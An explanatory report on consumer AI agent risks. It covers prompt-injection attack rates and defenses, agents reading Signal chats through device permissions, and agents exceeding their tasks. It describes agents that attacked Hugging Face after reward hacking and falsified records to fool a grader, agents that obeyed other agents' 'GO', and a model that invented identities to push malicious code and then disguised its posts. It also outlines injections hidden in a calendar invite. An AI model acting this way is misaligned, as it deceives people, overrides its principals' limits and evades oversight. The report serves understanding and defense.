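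Gray Swan also runs a benchmark that compares models from different developers. In the September version, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1. The lowest rate for another developer's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. In the earlier July version, the rates were 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan measured the rates, but developers helped build the benchmark, and these results come from Anthropic's own cards.

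*Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average attack success rate, 93.9%, against four agent programs, including OpenClaw and Claude Code. The attacker in these tests controlled the user's messages as well as some of the tool results, so the figure covers users who misuse their own agents. It is weak evidence of how often a stranger who can only send an email would succeed.

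### A hundred attempts at 1%

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high overall risk. If n independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1% and n = 100, that is 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test from 2025, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. The formula would predict 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Apparently attacks almost always fail in some situations and succeed quickly in others. Opus 5's results on the computer test are an extreme case. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. In that scenario, about one attempt in 13 succeeded.

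This clustering lowers the risk for most users but raises it for anyone whose task resembles the weak scenario. It gives little protection against mass mailing. If an attacker emails 100,000 people whose agents read the message, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, he can expect 100 victims whether or not the attempts are independent. Clustering only makes his results more uneven, so that most of his emails fool no agents and a few fool many.

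On the other hand, Anthropic's tests with Gray Swan's tool are in some ways harder on the agent than real attacks. The attacker practices on the test scenarios and can try again hundreds of times. A real criminal usually doesn't know how his target's agent is set up, and every failed attempt increases the chance that someone notices him.

### How the defenses work

Developers first train the model by showing it many injections and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. OpenAI has also trained a model to play the attacker, according to Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. The attacker model tries out attacks in simulation, predicts how the target will respond and refines them, so that OpenAI can find weaknesses before criminals do. Training adds no extra step for the user, but it only makes the model less likely to follow an injection and can't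 guarantee that it won't.

A second approach puts filters around the model. Anthropic's "probes" inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode pairs the probes with the classifier that handles approvals in the user's place. In the false bill example, the probe might catch the white text, and the classifier might catch the payment to an unknown account. If each misses one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but the protection is weaker if the same wording tends to fool both. The probes on their own have had mixed results. In the July computer test, they reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.1% to 5.1%. Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", which isolates untrusted text from the rest of the input, according to PYMNTS's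 *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

The third defense is asking the user to confirm an action, but people stop reading approval prompts. To protect against injection, the prompt also has to show the detail that the attacker changed. "Pay $84 to your electricity supplier?" would not have exposed the false bill, but "This account number is new" might have.

Published defenses of these kinds have often looked strong against known attacks and then weakened once attackers adapted. A more ambitious approach is to design the agent so that a fooled model can't do much harm. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and can only supply values for the program. Ordinary software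 runs the program, tracks where each value came from and applies fixed rules to it.

To pay the electricity bill, the first model would write a program that finds the latest bill, extracts the amount and the account number, and pays. It would write the program before any email was opened, and the program would have no forwarding step, so a hidden instruction to forward the bank's codes would have no effect. The program could still extract the stranger's account number. However, the software would record that the number came from an email, and a rule could allow payments only to payees the user has already approved.

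An agent completes fewer tasks with CaMeL. It can't do whatever the landlord asks in his email, since nobody can write the program for that task without reading the email first. It also struggles when a web page doesn't match the plan. Someone has to write the rules too, and the stricter they are, the more questions the user has to answer. CaMeL therefore suits routine jobs like paying bills better than open-ended ones, although many people want a general-purpose agent for open-ended jobs.

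### Can developers solve it?

In December 2025 OpenAI conceded that prompt injection is unlikely ever to disappear completely. It compared the problem to scams, which people can reduce but not eliminate, and acknowledged that Atlas's agent mode gives attackers more to target. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that developers may never fully mitigate such attacks, Fox News reports.

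Anthropic's staff sounded more optimistic after the July results. Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder went further with the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) takes a middle position in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He considers prevention impossible in general but sees developers getting better at blocking particular attacks.

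Cherny and OpenAI can both be right, because successful attacks on the best-protected agents have become rare in tests, but nobody has shown that they're impossible. The Decoder's headline overstates the result of a test of 129 scenarios, especially since the zero success rate was for Opus 5 in Anthropic's own product with auto mode on. Without the safeguards, 3.7% of attempts against the same model succeeded. People who run OpenClaw at home choose their own model and protections, so their risk could be close to Anthropic's best figure or many times higher. When one of their agents logs in to a bank, the bank can't easily tell how high the risk is.

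## Access wider than the user intended

The damage an accident or a planted instruction can do depends on what the agent can reach, which is often more than its user realizes. Phones and computers grant some permissions by function, such as reading notifications or taking screenshots, and these usually apply to every app on the device. People tend to think of access in terms of apps, so someone who connects their calendar but not their bank may not realize that these permissions can cover the bank's app too.

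Suppose the user with the $84 bill connects her agent only to her email and calendar. When her phone prompts her during set-up, she also lets the agent read her notifications because she wants it to notice when a parcel is due. The agent can now read the preview of any message from her sister, doctor or employer, in any app, although its settings page still lists only email and calendar as connected services.

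| Permission | Ordinary use | What an agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Showing alerts on a smartwatch | Read incoming messages in any app that shows previews |
| Screenshots | Saving or sharing a picture of the screen | Read whatever is on display |
| Accessibility | Reading the screen aloud, or pressing buttons for someone who can't | Read and operate almost any app |
| Full Disk Access (Mac) | Making backups | View, change or delete files across the system |

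### Muse and a message on Signal

In autumn 2026, Meta's AI agent Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," the employee wrote in an internal post. A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. Reuters reported the incident on 18 November, in a story The Straits Times carried as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

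To find out what had happened, Reuters ran tests with the help of Signal employees and the AI Now Institute, a research group concerned with how AI affects society. They asked Muse to read Signal messages on three kinds of device.

- On an Android phone, Muse took the text from the phone's notifications.
- On a Mac, it used the accessibility functions to go to Signal, took screenshots of the chats, extracted the text and reproduced it in the Muse app.
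- On an iPhone, the same requests failed.

Signal's end-to-end encryption stops anyone between the sender and the recipient, including Signal, from reading a message. Shivam explains in *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* that Muse read the text on the recipient's device after decryption, without breaking the encryption or needing the keys or access to Signal's servers.

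The tests show what the permissions allow, but not how often Muse uses them this way. The testers asked for the messages, whereas the employee got her reminder unprompted. Signal also campaigns against this kind of access, so its staff were not neutral testers. But Meta replied that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant, so the two sides seem to agree on how Muse got the messages.

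The other complaints from Meta's staff are harder to judge. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions. One employee was discussing fishing conditions with Muse when it told him the balances of two bank accounts, though he had never discussed banking with it. Another reported that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta's spokesperson called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, details the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. Meta also says its employees use different versions of Muse from the public's, according to UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*. This difference makes the staff posts weaker evidence about the public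 app, but it doesn't explain the access to Signal, which people outside Meta reproduced.

### Did the users agree?

Meta's defense is true but incomplete. Someone did press "Allow", and an agent can't work on a computer it can't see. Google similarly pointed out that Android users must deliberately grant access to notifications.

However, agreeing to a permission doesn't mean agreeing to everything an app might do with it. Muse links to other apps through a feature called Connectors, and Meta assures users that they have full control over which apps they connect. A reasonable user would take this to mean that Muse can't read apps they haven't connected. In the tests, Muse bypassed Connectors by using the permissions from set-up. Both of Meta's statements can be literally true only if reading an app's messages doesn't count as connecting to it.

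Meta could narrow this gap without waiting for Apple or Google. Muse's harness could discard notifications from apps the user has not connected and block Muse from taking screenshots of those apps. Muse would then have roughly the access the user thought she had agreed to.

### What Apple changed

In October, Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose people's files, emails and messages. On 16 November it released macOS 27.3 beta 2, a test version of its Mac software with tighter controls. In the previous version, a single setting let an app read and send email, edit contacts, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps, according to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*. Apple has split that setting into "Accessibility", for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection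 Override", for other software that needs to control apps.

With the override setting, a user can let an agent use her email app but not her messages. She can also make the agent ask each time. The menu bar shows when one app is controlling another. Full Disk Access remains, but Apple now encourages users to limit it to particular folders.

The update seems to restrict agents less than Reuters suggested when it reported that the route Muse had used on the Mac was effectively closed. A later Reuters story, published in The Korea Times as *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages*, adds that the new permissions offer agents similar abilities, with more warnings. The new rules also apply only to new requests, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). Someone who gave an agent broad access in October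 may therefore be as exposed as before, unless she changes her settings. Most Mac users also did not have the update yet, because Apple was expected to release it to the public only in December.

### Signal's block and its limits

On 20 November Signal began blocking screenshots of its chats on phones. It was mainly targeting Siri AI and Gemini, the assistants that Apple and Google build into their operating systems. These assistants can read the screen to answer questions and carry out tasks.

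| Device | What Signal does | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone with iOS 27 | Blocks screenshots by default. The user can turn this off, or pause it for ten minutes | Message data already stored on the device |
| Android phone | Blocks screenshots once it detects an assistant trying to read the screen | Assistants it fails to detect, notifications, and stored data |
| Mac | Nothing automatic. It advises users to add Signal to the list of apps that Siri may not read | Screenshots and stored data |

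Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, calls its screenshot block "incomplete". It probably wouldn't have stopped Muse in either of the tests where Muse succeeded. On Android, Muse read notifications, which the block doesn't cover, according to Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents*. On the Mac, Signal has no block. According to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*, Signal says Apple's tools for hiding a window work only for streaming and copy-protected media.

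Android users can stop agents from reading their messages through notifications. Signal has a setting called "No Name or Content", described in BGR's *Deleting Messages In Signal Doesn't Keep Them Private*, which keeps the message and its sender out of the alert. The user then has to open the app to see who wrote. BGR recommends the setting because the FBI recovered a Texas defendant's deleted Signal messages from his iPhone's store of past notifications. Apple has since fixed that problem, according to Techlore. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that message text was leaving Signal through notifications before AI agents came into use.

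### The other people in the conversation

Even if the Meta employee had knowingly let Muse read her Signal messages, nobody had asked her sister for consent, and her sister had no way of knowing. The sister's own Signal settings would not have helped, since Signal's block protects only the device it runs on.

The risk grows with the size of the group. If one person in ten used an agent that could read their chats, a random group of ten people would have a 65% chance of including at least one of them.

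Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* argues that this is mainly a matter of whether you can trust your contacts to respect your privacy, because anyone who receives a message can take a screenshot and store it online. This is a fair reply when somebody shares a single chat on purpose, but an agent may read all of a user's chats without her knowledge. However trustworthy the employee was, she could not have warned her sister about access she hadn't noticed.

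Muse runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on Meta's servers. If it reads a Signal message on a phone and works on it in the virtual machine, the text ends up in readable form on Meta's hardware. Meta says that each user's agent has its own virtual machine, which should keep one user's data away from other users, but not from Meta. If the sister deletes her message, or has set it to disappear after a day, any copy outside Signal is unaffected.

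One possible remedy is confidential computing, which protects data while a server processes it. Signal considers this insufficient because the AI provider would still decide how much privacy people get, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Signal Moves to Block iOS and Android AI Agents From Reading Chats*. Running the model on the user's own device avoids sending data to a server, but the model could still read things the user doesn't want it to. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025), a post on Signal's blog, warns that a local model with enough access could go through someone's files to build an advertising profile.

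Regulators have begun to consider people whose data reaches an agent through someone else. The Insider's *ИИ-агент Meta Muse без ведома пользователей читал их сообщения в Signal* reports that Ireland's data protection authority got the social network X to stop training AI on other people's data collected by its agent, Grok Bot. Such data includes, for example, a holiday photo sent to a friend who has connected the agent. The change covers only training, so the agent may still read the photo.

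### What a shared password gives away

Giving an agent a password is like granting it very broad permission without the site operator's knowledge. An agent in a logged-in browser can look exactly like its user. Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI browsers sneak past blockers and paywalls* found that websites could not distinguish the agent in OpenAI's Atlas from a person using ordinary Chrome. If the agent pays the wrong company $84, the bank's records will show that the customer made the payment. She may have trouble proving otherwise, and Muse's terms hold her responsible for the agent's actions anyway.

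An agent with a user's login can do anything the user can do on the site, so a login shared to pay a bill may also let the agent apply for a loan or change the account's email address. If the site sends password resets to that address, whoever controls the agent could lock the user out of the account.

An agent's access is harder to withdraw if the user gave it her password than if it has its own token. She can cancel a token without changing anything else, but to replace a password she has to choose a new one and enter it again on each of her devices. On some sites she must also end all open sessions, because a browser that is already logged in may stay logged in after the change. If she used the same password elsewhere, she has to change it there as well. These are among the reasons banks refuse shared passwords. Safer technical alternatives exist, but many smaller sites offer only a password,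 and there the user's only choice may be between sharing it and doing the job herself.

### What restrictions cost users

An assistant with little access to a user's information can't help much. An agent that can read email but not messages, for example, will miss a friend's text moving an appointment. If the Meta employee had wanted Muse to watch her messages, the reminder to write back to her sister would have been a good example of how an assistant can help. Some people will knowingly accept the loss of privacy in return for that help, as they already do when they let a human assistant read their mail.

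More control also means more interruptions. People who tried Apple's test version complained on Reddit that they could not dismiss the new indicator. One found it "super annoying", especially for apps he had already approved, such as those that arrange windows. Asking for consent every time also adds to approval fatigue.

Disabled people have more to lose from such restrictions. Signal's first screenshot block, in 2025, kept out Recall, a Windows feature that photographs the screen every few seconds. Signal admitted that the block might stop screen readers and magnifiers from working properly, and made it easy to turn off. Apple lets makers of assistive apps apply to keep the old permissions. However, assistive software may become hard to separate from agents, because an agent that operates every app on request could be the best accessibility tool available for someone who can't use a keyboard.

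Blocking screenshots also stops people from taking them to keep evidence of threats or to pass on an address. Partly for this reason, Signal decided against blocking them all the time on Android.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supports Signal's block. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, calls it "a useful new barrier" and welcomes its being on by default. EFF warns that assistants that read the screen may send encrypted chats to cloud servers without the user noticing, according to TechCentral.ie's *Signal blocks screenshots to stop AI agents reading chats*. But EFF opposes proposals to let website operators veto automated access in general, partly because such vetoes could shut out accessibility tools. These positions are compatible because Signal's block protects private conversations and the user can turn it off, while an operator's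 veto could apply to public pages and leave the user no say.

Whittaker wants operating systems to let app developers reliably declare their apps off-limits to agents, and to enforce those declarations. This would close the routes that Muse used, including notifications, and would protect people like the employee's sister better than any setting on one phone. The user's freedom depends on whether she could override this block, as she can with Signal's today. If she couldn't, Meta could use the same mechanism to keep other companies' agents out of WhatsApp while Muse continued to work there.

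## Agents that go beyond their task

An agent can exceed its permission even when it understands the job and no outsider has tricked it. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay her $84 electricity bill from her checking account and tells it not to use her savings. The checking account holds only $60, so the agent moves $24 from savings, pays the right supplier and reports that it has paid the bill.

An agent is most likely to go beyond its task when its training rewarded reaching goals, the permitted method is slow or doesn't work, and another method is available.

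Mistakes have a different cause. The agents that wiped live databases mostly misunderstood the system, and correct information might have stopped them. The agent that takes money from the savings account understands the facts. It also doesn't need a lasting hostile aim, such as gathering money for some purpose of its own. An agent with that aim would take the savings even if the checking account held $500, whereas this one would pay the bill from checking and stop. The transfer looks the same in the bank's records either way, so investigators have to read the agent's reasoning, or rerun the task with a permitted way to complete it and see whether the agent still oversteps.

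### How training can reward it

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. A grader can usually check the result more easily than how the agent got it.

Suppose nobody has noticed that a training task is impossible as written, and a model attempts it 1,000 times. The 995 honest attempts score zero, while five attempts fool the grader and score one. Training strengthens whatever those five did, because nothing else earned a reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent used a flaw in the testing system to copy the original and received a high reward. Its reasoning included a question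 about whether this was allowed, followed by the conclusion "We just need solve. Fine."

Cheating can raise an agent's average score. Suppose success is worth one point, and the permitted route succeeds with probability p and the forbidden route with probability q. If the grader catches the agent cheating with probability d and then deducts c points, the forbidden route scores higher on average when q − dc > p. If the task is impossible by the permitted route, p is zero, and if the grader never checks the method, d is zero. When both are true, the forbidden route scores higher on average if it has any chance of success.

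One remedy is to award s points for correctly reporting that the task can't be done. A model then gains by cheating on an impossible task only if q − dc > s. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that give credit for such reports. But a model can't always tell an impossible task from a hard one, and if s is too large, it may learn to give up early, for example by abandoning a booking at the first error message.

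Nobody scores the agent when it pays a real bill, but habits strengthened in training can carry over to real work.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, hundreds of them cooperated to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

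The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They later gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

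The impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way.

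Most of the agents did not need to attack anyone. They had worked out the codes days earlier, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would reject a code obtained in the wrong way. METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

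OpenAI missed several warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out when the company published its findings. The dates below come from OpenAI, METR and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
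| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI rebuilds it, which happens to erase the board, and resumes testing. Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it, having reported it to the police |
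| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents and then to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The victim made the attack public three days before OpenAI's alert. The best opportunity to stop the attack was in late May, but the people who led the response to the July crash did not know what their colleagues had seen.

### Did the agents know it was out of bounds?

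METR read some 1,300 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts the claim in an early Fortune (2026) account, published a month before, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The same account quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, whose impression was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

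A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. When another suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a third vetoed this as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. No agent alerted a human, and at most six considered it.

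Carreira's impression that the agents were not trying to do damage is better supported. METR had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and it labeled 97 as interested in the grader. Agents worked hard to falsify the record of their own actions, but they did this to fool the grader and seldom mentioned hiding anything from people. One agent could have shut down or deleted Hugging Face's machines but decided not to.

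The hardest behavior to explain is how much the agents helped each other. Some deliberately ruined their own chances on a task to run an experiment that might help the rest, which doesn't fit the simple picture of a model rewarded for completing its own task. OpenAI trains some agents to work in teams, and believes the habit spread to agents that should have worked alone. Agents also accepted orders from each other, which is much the same weakness that lets a stranger's email redirect a payment. One agent stopped because it had no authority to harm a real company's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorization.

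OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but METR's inquiry did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had shut it down. Most transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to analyze them. METR found no sign that Sol had lied, but could not rule this out. The transcripts therefore mostly support the view that the agents shared the goal of passing the test, but they don't show whether any agent had aims that would have outlasted it.

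### 19 actions in 122 runs

Something similar happened two weeks later when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organizations, or otherwise beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents live internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with hacking.

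| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code, but he refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

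The 21% figure is less reliable than it looks. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort. It also left public instructions and accounts that agents in later runs found and used, so the nine runs are not independent cases.

AISI also found that agents sometimes overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. In a number of other runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. A human security tester wouldn't need to be told not to deceive strangers, and AISI had assumed the same of models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as people intend.

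It is also less clear than in the Hugging Face case that the agents knew what they were doing. They were working on a simulated network, and AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognized that the people it was deceiving were real.

Anthropic has also reported recent incidents. AISI sees these incidents, along with its own and OpenAI's, as a sign that harm can come from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research organization, as well as from people who misuse public models.

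### What this says about an agent that pays bills

These results can't be used as failure rates for consumer agents. In every test, the agents' task was to break into something, so an agent went out of bounds by attacking the wrong target. An agent paying an electricity bill would have to start hacking unprompted to do the same. The agents at OpenAI also had unusually large budgets, and many ran for days, while most household errands end within minutes, whether or not the agent succeeds.

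Ordinary products also have protections that the tests lacked. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises computer systems while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in the ChatGPT harness with its usual standing instructions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate. A hundredfold drop would leave one case in 1,000 if the starting rate were 10%, but one in 100,000 if it were 0.1%. Someone who runs an OpenAI model in OpenClaw may also get much less of the benefit, because the harness and instructions differ from ChatGPT's.

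Judging how often agents go beyond their task also requires knowing how many runs were uneventful. AISI published its total of 122 runs, 112 of which stayed within bounds. For the Hugging Face attack, METR says only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents; the exact figure was withheld. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% took part. However, most of the others apparently never found the message board, and almost all of the agents already using it when the attack began joined in. The low percentage therefore reflects how few agents had the opportunity to join more than how many would have declined.

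METR argues in a proposal reported by The Decoder that investigators would need to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar incidents to work out how common such behavior is. Investigators were unable to do either at OpenAI.

A consumer's agent can overstep without hacking anything. The agents in ExploitGym had to break out of an isolated system before they could reach Hugging Face, but the agent paying the electricity bill is already logged in to the bank and can reach the savings account with one click. The permitted way to do a task also often fails in everyday life, for example because a train is full or a card has expired.

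Some evidence also comes from everyday work, including Anthropic's 52 cases of coding agents going further than the user wanted, the token that PocketOS's agent found and used, and the OpenClaw agent that phoned a restaurant when it couldn't book online. None of these agents attacked an outside company, but each found its own way around an obstacle or a limit. AISI has no clear indication that anything like its own incident has happened outside testing.

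The tests show that current models can knowingly and persistently go beyond their task when they meet an obstacle, and that the people running them may not find out until days later. We don't know how often an agent with a bank login would do this, but it is probably rare in well-protected products. The likely harm is also smaller than in the Hugging Face attack, such as a transfer from the wrong account or a booking the user didn't want.

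### What developers changed

OpenAI has moved its research systems into more isolated environments and restricted their internet access. It also requires software to monitor the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during any training or testing that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That test favors the monitors, because OpenAI refined them after learning what had happened, and the next incident may look different.

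AISI now requires testers to justify internet access and checks that tasks have a permitted solution. It is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. On 1 October it published an update on these changes and the work that remained.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt stronger containment will be enough as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken, to distrust instructions from other agents, and to stay within their permissions even when they find a password. Consumers stand to benefit more from this training than from better laboratory security, because their agents use the trained models.

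The first results are mixed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September, is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions, lose data or get around controls in tests of realistic browsing and office work. These tests are the most relevant to someone who wants an agent to pay a bill, but OpenAI ran them on its own product.

On 28 September, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks took place only in simulations.

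Both findings may be right. Astra could be better behaved in an office and still more dangerous in a hacking exercise, where its greater skill gives it more ways to go wrong. Neither result shows what Astra would do on a household errand inside another company's harness.

Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites a finding from Astra's system card. Outside testers found that the model sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval and went ahead anyway. These were simulations, and Socket sells protection against supply chain attacks. But the results illustrate why people who build agents need a check in the harness and can't rely on the model to ask for permission.

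## Predicted harm in physical systems and from many agents at once

In the cases so far, agents lost or leaked data, wasted money or broke into computers. Researchers and governments also worry about agents that injure people, agents that overwhelm a bank or public service by acting at once, and agents that nobody can stop. Most of these harms exist only as forecasts or demonstrations. Stein, who counted the 177,000 agent tools, considered structural harm, which affects whole markets or institutions, still mostly theoretical. But several of the steps that would lead to such harms have already happened separately.

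### From a calendar invitation to a boiler

A language model turns on a heater much as it pays a bill. The harness sends the model's request to the manufacturer's server or to a hub in the home, which switches the heater on. Smart locks, lights and shutters work the same way. With a robot, the model typically chooses the steps, such as going to the kitchen and picking up a cup, while other software moves the motors. To affect a car or a factory, an agent would usually have to go through the maker's app or the company's office network, because the controllers that apply the brakes or open a valve run their own fixed programs.

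*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, points out that a model's false belief is only misinformation until the model can act on it. It also warns that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one looks harmless. An agent might silence a carbon monoxide alarm that keeps waking its user, close the windows against the cold, and turn up a gas boiler. A harness that checked each request separately might allow all three.

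An outsider can also cause such actions. In a demonstration presented in August 2025, three security researchers took over the devices in a Tel Aviv apartment by hiding instructions for Gemini, Google's assistant, in a calendar invitation. The lights went out, the shutters over four windows rolled up and the boiler came on, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reports that the devices responded only after the user thanked Gemini for summarizing the calendar, so a real victim would have had little reason to suspect the invitation.

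Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reports that the researchers told Google before going public and that Google says it has fixed the specific flaws, though experts warn that similar ones remain. Engadget describes attacks of this type as "exceedingly rare".

The demonstration showed that a stranger's text can make the assistant operate a device in someone's home. It did not cause an injury or a burglary. A burglar would also need a target whose lock is connected to the assistant, the address, and someone at the door at the right moment. To cause a fire or an explosion with a boiler, an attacker would have to get past its built-in safety cut-out, which Gemini does not control.

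### Delay, faulty sensors and no undo

A model may need a second or more to write each request, and the network adds more delay. The delay doesn't matter for a heater, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 meters every second. If an agent took two seconds to notice an obstacle and request the brakes, the car would cover 56 meters before it began to slow down. Engineers therefore leave such reactions to fast, specialized software inside the vehicle.

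Sensors cause a different problem. An agent that doubts the amount on a bill can check it on the supplier's website, but it often has only one thermometer and so can't check the temperature. If the thermometer has fallen against a cold window and reads 12 degrees, an agent told to keep the room at 20 will go on heating it because each new reading is still too low, although a person in the room would notice the mistake within minutes.

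The physical world also can't be restored from a backup. An agent that unlocks the front door by mistake can lock it again, so the action looks reversible in a log, but relocking the door won't return anything a thief took in the meantime. Rules that require approval only before "irreversible" actions could easily miss such cases unless the people writing them consider the consequences as well as the command.

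### Why power stations are harder to reach

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from the United States and six other countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that run physical processes such as dams, water treatment and traffic signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

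CISA warns that a model may produce a plausible but false reading, give different answers to the same input, or respond too slowly for the process it controls, and that engineers may be unable to find out why it made a decision. It also warns that where AI directly adjusts equipment, a problem can get worse before staff notice, and that staff who rely on the system may forget how to run the plant by hand.

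The guidance allows plants to use AI. Predictive models trained for one narrow job already help to spot failing machines, while language models are mostly used in the company's offices, where they may process data copied from the plant. The agencies recommend keeping language models outside the plant by sending data out without giving the AI permanent access to the plant's systems. They also recommend that a human be involved before AI changes anything in the plant, that conventional controls take over if the AI fails, and that logs record the AI's actions under its own identity.

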